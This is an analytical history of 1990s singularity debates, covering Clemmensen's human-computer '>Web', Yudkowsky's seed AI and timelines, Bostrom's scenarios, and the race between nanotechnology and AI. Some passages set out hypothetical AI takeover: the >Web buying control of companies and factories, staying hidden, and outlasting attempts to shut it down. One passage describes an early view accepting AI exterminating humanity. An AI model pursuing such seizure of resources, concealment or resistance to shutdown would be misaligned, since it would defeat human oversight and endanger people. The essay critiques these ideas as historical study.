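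He was less optimistic about biology. He couldn't see how genetic engineers could quickly produce a more intelligent humanity, though he allowed that they might grow a "wet computer" of massive capacity. He thought neural implants would help only if the brain had untapped potential and lacked only a good enough connection to the outside, which he considered unproven. Traditional artificial intelligence, which tried to work out how humans think and write it as a program, had disappointed him. But he thought newer methods, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, might succeed alone or in combination.

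### A person with a joystick

Clemmensen expected the first superhuman designer to be one or more people and a computer system working so closely together that they counted as a single entity, which he called the ">Web". The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer system would store and retrieve information, do the heavy calculation and present the results. He favoured this route because it required no breakthrough in AI or neuroscience, and because every part of it had an immediate practical use, so companies could develop it a step at a time.

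Clemmensen modelled the interface on video games. Games such as *Doom* and the flight simulator *Fury 3* already gave players information as fast as they could take it in. New software would turn a technical problem into a similar moving scene. If the problem had more than three dimensions, the program would represent the rest through time, colour, texture, and objects such as aeroplanes or animals. The person would steer through the scene with a joystick and a microphone, which Clemmensen thought could convey decisions as fast as anyone could make them. He believed the hardware of 1996 was probably adequate and the software was the hard part. He therefore concluded that the most cost-effective way to hasten the singularity was to improve programmers' tools, which the >Web would later use on itself.

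The essay doesn't discuss how this division of labour limits the speedup. If people account for a fraction h of the time a design cycle takes, infinitely fast machines can speed up the cycle by a factor of at most 1/h. If people account for a tenth of the time, for example, the gain is at most tenfold. Clemmensen wanted the >Web to finish rewriting its software within a few hours, but a person who makes a decision every five seconds can make only 3,600 in five hours.

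In *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* (1998), Clemmensen suggested that the human-computer pair would rapidly enlarge its computer half and might then choose to "decouple" from the human. To manage alone, however, the computers would have to set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, abilities he had assigned to people because machines lacked them. His route therefore still requires a breakthrough in AI, but at a later stage. He could plausibly have answered that a pair more inventive than any human would make the breakthrough quickly, but the route would then depend on AI being easy for a mind only modestly better than the best human one.

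A programmer directing AI systems in 2026 is the nearest thing yet to the >Web. But that partnership worked well only after large advances in neural networks, the breakthrough Clemmensen had hoped to do without. The machines now do much of the pattern recognition he left to people, and the programmer works mostly with text instead of flying through a scene.

### Hours, then weeks

Clemmensen divided the takeoff into phases. In the first, the >Web rewrites its own software until it makes the best possible use of every computer it can reach, probably all those on the Internet. He estimated that this would take "a few hours at most".

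In the second phase the >Web gets control of machinery. It buys controlling interests in companies, sends them designs for automated machine tools, uses those tools to build more tools, and orders more computers. Clemmensen thought a mind of human ability would need a few days to three weeks to organise this. The >Web might need only hours, since it could search public records for the firms with the best equipment and for those that needed work badly enough to start on an order at once.

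The third phase begins when the >Web controls enough machinery to build assemblers, or to build the machines that will build them. Clemmensen declined to predict what would happen after that. To show how strange the outcome might be, he suggested that the resulting entity, which he called S, could turn the Sun into a neutron star, because denser hardware computes faster.

The first phase ends when the software is as efficient as it can be on a fixed stock of computers. Clemmensen didn't estimate how large that improvement would be, although the timing of everything afterwards depends on it. A >Web that became a thousand times more capable might well take over a factory in a week, but one that became only twice as capable would have to wait for its orders to arrive, as a very good engineering firm does. In 1998, More and others objected that factories and institutions would slow down even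 a superintelligence.

He considered what people would do in the meantime. Some would feel threatened and try to shut down the networks, but nearly all economic activity would depend on them by then, so a shutdown would cause havoc and probably fail anyway. Others might realise that their work no longer mattered and stop turning up. That would be harmless in many jobs, but people would still have to run the power stations and deliver food for a few weeks.

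### One crossing brings the rest

If S can achieve anything that the laws of physics allow, it can develop every other technology on the list. Clemmensen concluded that any technology on the list could cause the singularity and that the rest would then follow at once. He added that if S kept humanity alive and stayed hidden at first, assemblers, neural implants and thinking machines would all seem to mature at the same moment, and nobody outside could tell which had come first.

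Rival forecasters of the period, one expecting nanotechnology in 2015 and another expecting AI in 2015, could both be right about the year, because whichever technology arrived first would deliver the other. It would still matter a great deal who or what crossed the threshold. By May 1998, Clemmensen thought that the first superintelligence might take over the world before a second one appeared, in which case nobody would ever build a pure AI from scratch.

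Clemmensen concluded that if the >Web was achievable soon, all work other than maintaining civilisation and building the >Web was "simply make-work". He reasoned that within an hour of coming into existence, the >Web could discover whatever humanity could discover in the next five years, which would make it about 44,000 times faster than everybody else combined. His conclusion depends on the >Web arriving soon. The Human Genome Project was under way in 1996 and published its first draft in 2001, and a government that had followed his advice would have cancelled it and received nothing in return.

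Clemmensen also argued that the sooner the singularity came, the better. If it was going to be bad, delay was probably futile, and if it was going to be good, it would come too late for everyone who died during the delay. He thought it was pointless to spend time designing a good singularity, because either another group would get there first or it would turn out the same way regardless.

The argument works only if nothing people do during the delay can change the odds. Roughly one per cent of the world's population dies each year, so, counting only people already alive, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of a fatal outcome by more than about one percentage point. Clemmensen himself worried that the >Web's first human partners might be fascists, communists or fundamentalists, and that it might "do something weird" until it outgrew their ideas. If its first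 partners can influence it at all, time spent choosing them isn't obviously wasted.

### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky discovered the idea of the singularity in the foreword to a library copy of Vinge's novella *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, he published "Staring into the Singularity", which he announced to the list in November 1996. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote that the essay would "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible smarter-than-human minds would be.

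The best-known argument for such a threshold is a series of speed doublings that Ehn gave as an example in 2008. Once computers match human researchers and take over making computers faster, each doubling still takes two years of thinking, but only half as much calendar time as the one before. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985, but Yudkowsky's version was the one that spread among the Extropians.

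The nth doubling takes 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ years, and the intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4 years. After t years, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the starting speed.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since the start | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 times |
| 10th | about 34 hours | 3.996 | 1,024 times |
| 30th | about 0.12 seconds | just under 4 | about a billion times |

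For the thirtieth doubling, in the last row, the series assumes that the machines can design new hardware, manufacture it and move into it in less time than light takes to circle the Earth. Faster hardware may well speed up thinking, but the argument includes no reason why a chip factory would speed up at the same rate. The series also assumes that each doubling requires the same two years of thought, which Hanson later attacked, and that another doubling is always possible.

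Yudkowsky used several versions of the argument. In *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, computers double in power every eighteen months, so the intervals add up to three years. He put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day at 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes a little under seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years, and three more years bring the date to about 2025, the year he gave. The version that Hanson quoted in 1998 has computers reaching human equivalence around 2035. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), a blog post, reproduces the opening of a later version, which gives 2021.

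The hardware arrived slightly early. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁷ calculations a second in 2018, but no explosion followed three years later. In the letter, the three years begin when computers "match human researchers", but the predicted date is based on operations per second. A machine can perform as many operations as a brain and still be unable to do research, as the supercomputers of 2018 were.

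Yudkowsky did not defend the series as a forecast. Even in the letter, he called the arguments "totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because bacteria also multiply exponentially without a dish of them outweighing the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. When Hanson challenged the series in September 1998, in the exchange that Finney and colleagues preserve, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified extending the doublings forever or giving AIs exactly human abilities. The series also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, which he expected to make the real event more abrupt.

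Yudkowsky called this a "least-case argument". He thought most people would accept that the world might become unrecognisable in a million years, so they objected only to the speed, which they were measuring by a human clock. Once machines do the thinking, a million years of thought need not take a million calendar years. The argument shows that the historical pace of progress need not limit a faster mind, but not how fast such a mind would progress, because Yudkowsky had just given up the only numerical part of his case.

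Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, had already pointed out that the speed-up would look different from inside. If everyone thinks and lives ten times faster, ten times as much happens each year, but progress seems no faster to them than before.

### Horizon and Transcend

In the statement he wrote for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky replaced the single curve with two loops. The slow one, which he called "Horizon", begins with the first person or machine to surpass humans in at least one field. Better minds produce better technology, which produces still better minds, but each cycle requires somebody to build something, such as a faster chip or a surgical enhancement. Meanwhile, wealth rises, societies break down, and the danger of war with nanotechnological weapons grows. This could continue for a generation.

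The fast loop, "Transcend", begins when the minds of the Horizon period write what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a program that can redesign itself to become more intelligent. He thought writing it would usually take less than a year. Because the program improves by changing its own code, it doesn't have to wait for a factory between improvements, and Yudkowsky thought the entire process could take a fraction of a second. He also thought a programmer might reach Transcend without passing through Horizon, and he recommended this "quick-kill" because it would avoid the wars.

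He argued that a seed AI can start out far less intelligent than a human, writing that "An acorn is not a tree." This puts his threshold well below Clemmensen's and is the most original part of his case. To start the loop, a program only has to be good enough at improving programs like itself. It doesn't need to talk, recognise faces or understand economics. If even that proved too hard for human programmers, he said, they could take shortcuts: copy designs from human DNA, watch how a child's brain develops, build the machine out of living neurons, or give the job to people whose brains had been surgically altered for it.

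Many programs improve themselves a little without setting off runaway improvement. An optimising compiler, which translates source code into fast machine code, can compile its own source and will then run faster. But it still applies the same optimisations, so compiling itself again gains nothing. The compiler lacks what Yudkowsky, in the exchange in Finney and colleagues, called a "supporting increment", an improvement that supports further improvement, either by freeing computing power for more optimisation or by adding the intelligence to design better processors. A seed AI crosses the takeoff threshold when its increments keep supporting new ones. *Why AI may not foom*, a later critical essay on the idea, notes that Yudkowsky came to compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, the image Turing had used in 1950.

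Eurisko, which the American researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, was the nearest thing to a seed AI at the time. It worked by rules of thumb, including some for finding better rules. In 1981 and 1982 it designed fleets that won a national tournament of a space-war game, with considerable help from Lenat. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have put the chance of a singularity at 5 per cent when Lenat ran it. Eurisko's discoveries became less frequent, and Lenat moved on to a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Its failure shows that the ability to rewrite one's own rules is not enough for progress to sustain itself. It doesn't rule out a threshold, since a pile of uranium slightly too small also fails to sustain a chain reaction.

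Yudkowsky printed "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts and insisted that this was a target, not a prediction. His guess matched Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, though he said he wouldn't be surprised if it happened the next day. In September 1998 he claimed that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a staff on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. With much less computing power, he thought the job might take ten years. By then he was treating the singularity as a project to organise, and *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to carry it out. He gave his reason for believing in it: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Nobody else could check that, and 2005 passed without a seed AI.

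### The loop that already runs

Several people on the list doubted that there was any threshold left to cross. In the exchange in Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan, a regular contributor, pointed out that engineers already used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably could not have designed current chips without their predecessors. He argued that this feedback had so far produced steady exponential growth. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but did not see why that should make growth explosive. Finney had said much the same in 1996, arguing that feedback from faster computers was why growth was already exponential.

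In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) replied to this objection by saying that computers had only recently begun to help build computers. He called productivity in hardware and software development "horrible" and thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough. His correspondent, Bryan Moss, argued instead that if machine help was already part of the trend, programmers might need something like artificial intelligence just to keep software growing at its present rate.

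Sullivan's objection is serious, and the best reply uses the same arithmetic that posed a problem for the >Web. As long as people do part of the work, they limit how much the loop can speed up. When they account for half the time, perfect machines can at most double the pace. At 10 per cent the limit is tenfold, and at 1 per cent a hundredfold. Cutting the human share from 50 to 40 per cent raises the limit only from 2 to 2.5, but cutting it from 1 per cent to zero removes the limit. Decades of steady automation can therefore look like ordinary exponential growth, and that pattern can still end abruptly when the last human step is automated.

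This is probably the strongest case for a sharp threshold, though neither Clemmensen nor Yudkowsky put it in these terms. On this argument, the threshold depends on the last step that people still perform, however many earlier ones machines have taken over. This also explains why Yudkowsky's software loop is more dangerous than the recursive chip design in his own series, because rewriting code involves fewer slow steps outside the machine. But removing people from the loop removes only the limit that people impose. Whether the machines then accelerate or run out of improvements depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, frames this as whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one, and nobody on the Extropians list in 1998 had a figure for those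 returns.

### A machine that would know what was right

Yudkowsky wanted the threshold crossed as soon as possible, for moral reasons. In 1998 he told readers of Hanson's discussion that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He argued that nobody had yet worked out what was ultimately good, and that a superintelligence would be better at working it out, more likely to act on the answer and more able to put it into effect. Until the answer was known, he thought the sensible goal was to create higher intelligence. If the new minds exterminated humanity, he believed their reasons would be so compelling that their victims would agree if they were equally intelligent.

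He saw that this assumed moral questions have true answers that any sufficiently intelligent mind can find. He admitted that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality depends on the observer and comes from evolution. He also drew an engineering rule from the assumption, which was that programmers should never impose goals on an AI, because a phrase such as "serve humans" might change meaning as the program rewrote itself. They should give it only goals that it could support by logic, so that if it began to reason badly, it would lose its goals and stop.

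In the same discussion, Bostrom called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being would abandon its goals for worthier ones. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, and found this implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one. His example shows that Yudkowsky's argument is missing a step, because skill at finding out what is true, including what humans think is good, doesn't by itself make a machine want to act on it.

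Yudkowsky gave up his position in stages. In September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he wrote that he had got "large chunks" of the 1996 essay wrong. In 1996 he had been sure that superintelligences would be ethical and that he would therefore survive to become one. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but he was no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. This doubt did not yet change his plans, since he thought humanity would eventually have to choose between the singularity and extinction.

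In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Eliezer Yudkowsky looked back on "the magnitude of my own folly" and traced it to a feeling that the future could not really turn out wrong. He now considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete. He kept the idea of a self-improving machine but dropped the belief that it would find the right goals by itself. This turned his reason for hurrying into a reason for caution, because a faster takeoff leaves less time to correct a mistake in the machine's goals. In a later interview, he said he would like people to scorn anyone who claimed to have a design for such a machine but could not show that its goals would stay stable through a billion rewrites.

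## Molecular manufacturing or superintelligence first

Clemmensen thought that whichever technology crossed the threshold first would deliver the rest at once, so their order hardly affected the date of the singularity. Others thought the order could decide whether anyone survived. The two leading candidates were the assembler, which could make things in enormous quantities, and the superintelligent machine, which could design them. Each looked like the best tool for producing the other. The dispute was over how soon the second would follow the first, and what people might do with the first in the meantime.

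### A copy every thousand seconds

Many Extropians learned about nanotechnology from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler described a replicator made of an assembler (in effect a molecular robot arm), a tiny computer and a stored set of instructions, with about a billion atoms in total. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. Drexler compared this with the time a bacterium takes to replicate under good conditions. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the passage.

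One replicator working alone would build 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also builds copies, the population doubles 36 times in those ten hours and reaches more than 68 billion. Drexler calculated that the replicators would together weigh a ton in less than a day, though he knew they would run out of chemicals before the numbers became absurd. The first assembler mattered so much to him because large-scale production could follow from a single machine too small to see.

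The timing depends heavily on the replicator's design. *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes a simple replicator that needs 10¹¹ steps to copy itself, which takes about 28 hours. A population of 10¹⁸ such machines could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to lay down about 7 grams of carbon an hour if each operation adds one atom. Growing that population from one machine takes 60 doublings, or 69 days. Drexler's replicator would reach the same population in 17 hours. That difference could be decisive for a government trying to respond to a rival's first assembler.

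In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo doubted that the comparison with bacteria was fair, because a bacterium depends on a food web to supply it with complicated molecules. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly, and he suspected that any replicator has to trade generality against speed. He also pointed out that a designer has fewer options when building from individual atoms than from large industrial parts. There might be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that can copy itself.

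The first objection applies mainly to replicators in the wild, since Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of prepared chemicals. The second is more serious, because only a complete working design could answer it, and nobody had one.

Drexler later moved away from free-floating replicators. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes a factory that takes in a solution of small organic molecules and makes a product weighing about a kilogram every hour. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory has ten stages, in which progressively larger machines join progressively larger components. Drexler also came to regret how people had read his earlier book. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-making organisation, he said he had used "universal assembler" in a section heading but had never argued that assemblers could be universal in the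 strong sense.

### The missing designs

Replication could produce a trillion assemblers, but they would still need instructions for where to put the atoms in an engine or a computer, and a product with billions of precisely placed parts is more than human engineers can specify by hand. Drexler expected AI to do much of this design work. In *Engines of Creation* he distinguished "technical AI", which would solve engineering problems, from "social AI", which would deal with people, and he thought a machine could become an excellent engineer without being able to hold a conversation. One of his examples was Lenat's Eurisko, which Yudkowsky also admired.

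Assemblers would in turn advance AI. They could build computers so small and fast that, by Drexler's estimate, a machine organised like a brain could think roughly a million times faster than a brain. At that rate, a year of design work would take about 32 seconds. He also expected engineers to use ordinary computers to design molecular machinery before anyone could build it, a practice he called design-ahead. A stock of finished designs would make the change more abrupt, because the owners of the first assembler could start producing useful or dangerous things immediately.

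Drexler did not need to say whether assemblers or AI would come first, because better design software would bring assemblers closer, and assemblers would make better computers to run the software. This is a good reason to expect the two breakthroughs close together, provided that hardware is what limits AI. A millionfold increase in speed only helps a program that already works, and in 1986 nobody knew how to write one that could do an engineer's job.

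### Bostrom's branches

Bostrom examined that proviso in his contribution to Hanson's 1998 discussion. He considered superintelligence and nanotechnology the two most important upcoming technologies, and said which would come first was an open question. He believed either would lead to the other fairly soon, but also worked through the cases in which it might not.

| What arrives | What follows, in Bostrom's view |
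|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It should develop nanotechnology quickly |
| Nanotechnology, and neural or evolved software works | Superintelligence, perhaps within a few years |
| Nanotechnology, software proves very hard, uploading works | The first, weak superintelligences may be uploads |
| Nanotechnology, software proves very hard, uploading fails | The singularity waits until one of the two problems is solved |
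| Nanotechnology without superintelligence | Very fast progress, but no singularity |
| Superintelligence without nanotechnology | Possibly still a singularity |

He gave no figure for "quickly" in the first case. In *The next 100 months*, a message from late 1999, Yudkowsky imagined the end of the process as a timetable for a single day. At 11 a.m. the assembler quietly reproduces throughout the Earth's atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity happens everywhere, with "No time to panic." In three hours, Drexler's replicator would double fewer than eleven times, producing under 2,000 copies, each barely visible under a microscope. Yudkowsky's timetable therefore requires either far faster copying or a large population of assemblers before 11 a.m. It also omits the hardest step, which is building the first assembler without the help of another.

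Bostrom thought that if nanotechnology came first, hardware more powerful than a brain would be easy to get. Researchers could then grow a mind from scratch with neural networks or genetic algorithms, which he rated above classical AI. His intuition was that this would take a fairly short time, though he said there was no way to be sure. If that approach failed, they could copy outstanding human brains and run them fast. The delay in the fourth row therefore requires both approaches to fail. They might well fail together, because a gap in our understanding of what neurons do could make it harder both to copy a brain and to imitate one.

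Bostrom differs most clearly from Clemmensen in the last two rows. Clemmensen had thought that an assembler would set off the singularity by producing vast computing power. Bostrom answered that computing power is useless without software, as is matter without designs. Complex machines and medical instruments would still pose huge design problems for human engineers, so he expected several years to pass before nanotechnology made most things. He thought superintelligence had no such bottleneck. Without nanotechnology it could not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but it could still change the world radically in a very short time, especially if thinking and experience themselves matter.

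This account is better than a simple list of triggers because it identifies what each technology lacks. Its weak point is the word "nanotechnology", which Bostrom used for a mature form that already included a nearly general assembler. A country with a crude, early version might lack both the brain-sized computers and the general manufacturing but still have new weapons. Bostrom's tree doesn't cover that period, which was the one that frightened Yudkowsky.

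### Beating the weapons

In 1996 Yudkowsky had hardly worried about nanotechnology. In his letter on the subject that November, he dismissed the world of *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a society where molecular manufacturing is an everyday convenience. He thought merely human minds would be displaced long before nanotechnology became so familiar.

By 1999 he feared it would arrive too early. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book for general readers, had already imagined how badly that might go. In one scenario, Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, Europe is second and the United States is catching up. Each side sees the military potential and starts secret programs, and strategists who play out the resulting wars "come away shaken."

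*The Plan to Singularity* set a deadline in response to this fear. Yudkowsky called AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He argued that humanity had to build an AI before somebody built nanotechnological weapons. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He stressed that these dates were his guess at how much time there was, not forecasts.

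He described the method behind the guess in the appendix, "Navigation". He estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress, assuming that no other technology on the list had arrived to speed it up.

| Technology | Expected date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
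| Headbands linking a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People whose brains were altered in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

He estimated when nanotechnology would arrive by interpolating between experts' guesses, including Drexler's forecast of 2015 in *Wired*. At first he gave a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the midpoint earlier after reports of laboratory breakthroughs and massive new investment, probably including the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in January 2000.

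AI was therefore ten years behind. Its developers would have to make twenty years of progress in ten to finish by 2010, or work at four times the current rate to finish by 2005. Yudkowsky thought this was possible because money and programmers could speed up AI much more easily than they could speed up uploading, which he ruled out as a competitor. He advised people who preferred uploading not to sabotage AI projects, since infighting would make both kinds of singularity less likely and a war more likely.

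He planned to get the extra speed by building an AI industry. Volunteers would develop the basic AI architecture in the open, as they had developed the Linux operating system, and companies would pay to extend it because it made software cheaper. The AI would first be used for debugging. He thought AI was naturally suited to source code, and he compared human programmers, who evolved no special faculty for code, to blind painters. He estimated that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years.

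### How much risk to accept

"Navigation" also explained how to choose between plans. A planner estimates the probability of each future under each action, multiplies it by that future's value, and picks the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action gives a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of the Singularity. Another reduces those chances to 20 and 45 per cent.

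If the Singularity is worth 100, war −100 and any other future 0, the first action scores 50 − 30 = 20 and the second scores 45 − 20 = 25, so the second is better. If war is worth only −40, the first action is better, by 38 to 37. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never done such sums. He used the underlying principle that only the changes in probability matter, and he trusted it only when rough numbers gave a clear answer.

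He thought they did in this case. In his view, life as we know it ends either when people destroy themselves or when they invent better minds, so anything that shifts probability from the first outcome to the second is worth doing. He concluded that humanity could not be picky about what kind of Singularity it got.

That conclusion holds only if every Singularity would be much better than a war. If a hurried AI might exterminate humanity, that risk must be counted too, and hurrying is justified only if it removes more danger than it adds. Yudkowsky had conceded in 1998 that a superintelligence might take people apart for their atoms. Ranking nanotechnology as the greater danger also treats the two dangers as more independent than they are, because by his own account a superintelligence would build assemblers almost at once. The weapons would still become possible if AI came first, but the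 AI would control them, which is safer only if its goals match people's.

The case for expecting war was also weaker than the deadline suggested. Yudkowsky argued that nuclear weapons have built-in characteristics that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. This is plausible, because enriching uranium takes large plants that satellites can see, while a replicator could multiply in a basement, and a country a week ahead might disarm its rival before it could retaliate. But he also wrote that he couldn't find any explanation of what stages nanotechnology would go through, what each stage would make possible, or how long the software would take. Bostrom's point about design applies to weapons as well. If human engineers need years to design complex products for an assembler, the leader's advantage grows more slowly, and governments have more time to negotiate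 inspections.

His remedy, an open-source AI industry, might also have sped up nanotechnology, because better programming tools help everyone who writes software, including people who simulate molecules. That could have undermined the Plan, which depended on AI advancing faster than nanotechnology.

### If nanotechnology won anyway

Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before superintelligence. When he announced the Plan on the Extropians list, his table of contents listed "If nanotech comes first" at 28 kilobytes, more than the whole of "Navigation".

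His first priority there was the survival of the species. He proposed stations, most likely in space, that could support life indefinitely and grow into a society of reasonable size. They had to be out of the line of fire and in operation before military nanotechnology existed. Since people in 2000 could not build them, he suggested designing the stations in advance and launching them as soon as nanotechnology made it possible. But the stations would then be in a race with the weapons, and a self-sufficient colony is surely harder to build than a bomb.

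He thought the most effective use of design-ahead would be to write a seed AI that was too inefficient for any existing computer and keep it ready for the first molecular computers, which might be among the earliest products of nanotechnology. The AI would make up for its lack of insight with huge searches. As evidence, he cited IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He believed that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second while Kasparov examined two, and concluded that it was about a billionth as smart as Kasparov and had won by brute force.

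Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but the error hardly affects the argument. A bigger problem is that chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can search blindly and still recognise a good line. A program looking for a better mind needs some way to recognise one, and Yudkowsky assumed that it would already have "the ability to understand what needs improving". This strategy is Bostrom's second branch with the software prepared beforehand. It shortens the dangerous gap only if the programmers know that a program will work before they have a computer that can run it.

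If the program failed, a few people might let doctors attach molecular devices to their neurons in the hope of becoming intelligent enough to write a better one. Yudkowsky himself recognised that weapons would probably come first, because machines that can work safely inside a brain are far more advanced than weapons that work in the open air. He recommended getting to know Zyvex, a Texas company that was trying to build an assembler, so that his group would have access when the breakthrough came. In case of nuclear war, he wanted a record of AI research stored somewhere like Australia, because he expected civilisation to recover within ten to fifty years and face the same race again.

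He soon gave up the Plan's organisation but kept its aim. After he and his backers founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the document was obsolete. The institute would not work through open source and might not need an industry. Instead, a private team would design the seed AI in three stages, because he now thought the job would take fewer resources than he had believed. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case that estimate was wrong. The note did not withdraw the claim about nanotechnology.

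### The race as it turned out

Nanotechnology missed Yudkowsky's forecast by a wide margin. As of late 2026, his whole 95 per cent range has passed, and nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler of Drexler's kind, let alone one that can copy itself. Others were also too optimistic. In 2005 IEET, a transhumanist think tank, published a statement by nanotechnology specialists who declined to say when human-level AI might arrive, if ever, but confidently predicted general-purpose molecular manufacturing within ten years. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls a comparison of seven futurists' thirty-year forecasts from 1995 in which Drexler came last. He had expected complete assemblers by 2026, along with uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

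Laboratories have made progress on a much smaller scale. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms, and others later used the tip of a microscope to make and break chemical bonds. Zyvex now sells an instrument that removes hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with a precision of less than a nanometre. But these tools are slow and work on one small patch at a time. At one atom a second, a microscope would need about 32 years to place the billion atoms in Drexler's replicator, even if every placement succeeded. Chemists and biologists have gone further with molecules that assemble themselves, folding DNA into chosen shapes and designing new proteins.

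The missed dates do not settle whether assemblers are possible. Open Philanthropy's review of the subject lists the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley and Britain's Royal Society among Drexler's critics. Smalley argued that the fingers of a molecular arm would be too fat to fit around the atoms they had to place, and too sticky to let them go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. He said his machines would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, much as an enzyme does, and he called building literally "atom by atom" an inaccurate popularisation. This answers Smalley's objection as he put it, but not Szabo's, since nobody has produced a complete design and shown that it works. Public funding also partly explains the delay, because the American initiative that had encouraged Yudkowsky spent most of its budget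 on materials, electronics and medicine, and very little on assemblers.

AI did not need molecular computers, because neural networks learned to write programs and prove theorems on large numbers of ordinary chips. Bostrom was therefore right to prefer neural networks to the classical approach and to expect them to work once the hardware was good enough, although the hardware came from a source outside his tree. Yudkowsky was right that programming would be a natural early market for AI. The Plan's urgency, however, depended on his prediction that molecular manufacturing would come ten years before AI, and AI is now far ahead.

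The record also supports part of Drexler's claim about design. In 2024 the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Drexler had proposed protein engineering as a route to molecular machinery in 1981. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, a forecast of AI in the 2020s and 2030s, suggests that AI might shorten the time between making nanomachines in a laboratory and putting them to major use. That is a long way from Bostrom's first branch, in which a superintelligence goes on to produce a general assembler. Nobody can test that branch until a superintelligence exists, and his claim that nanotechnology alone would fall short of a singularity is also untested.

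Yudkowsky has since reversed his ranking of the dangers. Aaronson's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the 2025 book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which warns that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with. The method in "Navigation" still applies under the new ranking. Assemblers are nowhere close to being built, so hurrying AI prevents very little nanotechnological war. If AI itself is also likely to be fatal, the method now supports stopping AI development instead of rushing to beat a deadline.

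## Enhanced and uploaded humans before machine minds

Vinge and Hanson both argued that people might cross the takeoff threshold before any program did. Vinge made the case in 1993 for improving living people, and Hanson made it in 1994 for copying their brains into computers. Both started from the fact that the human brain already works, so nobody would have to discover how to build a mind from nothing. Their critics on the Extropians list objected that people take too long to improve, though they didn't dispute that starting point.

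### A mind that already works

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that AI researchers have to work out what people really are and then build machines that are all of that, while anyone improving an existing person can skip the first step because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He offered two precedents that he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms drive much of evolution.

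Vinge listed projects that a computer science department could begin in 1993. A person and a program could search together for the best solution to a problem with many variables, with the program displaying the possible solutions as a landscape and the person guiding the search by intuition. Artists could treat graphics software as a partner instead of a labour-saving tool. Decision-support systems could take guidance from users as well as give them answers, and office networks could make a committee more effective than its members, partly by keeping egos out of the discussion. He also wanted portable interfaces that let people use a computer away from a desk. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all these projects. In the version he gave to NASA, *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he added that it might "run us into the Singularity before anything else".

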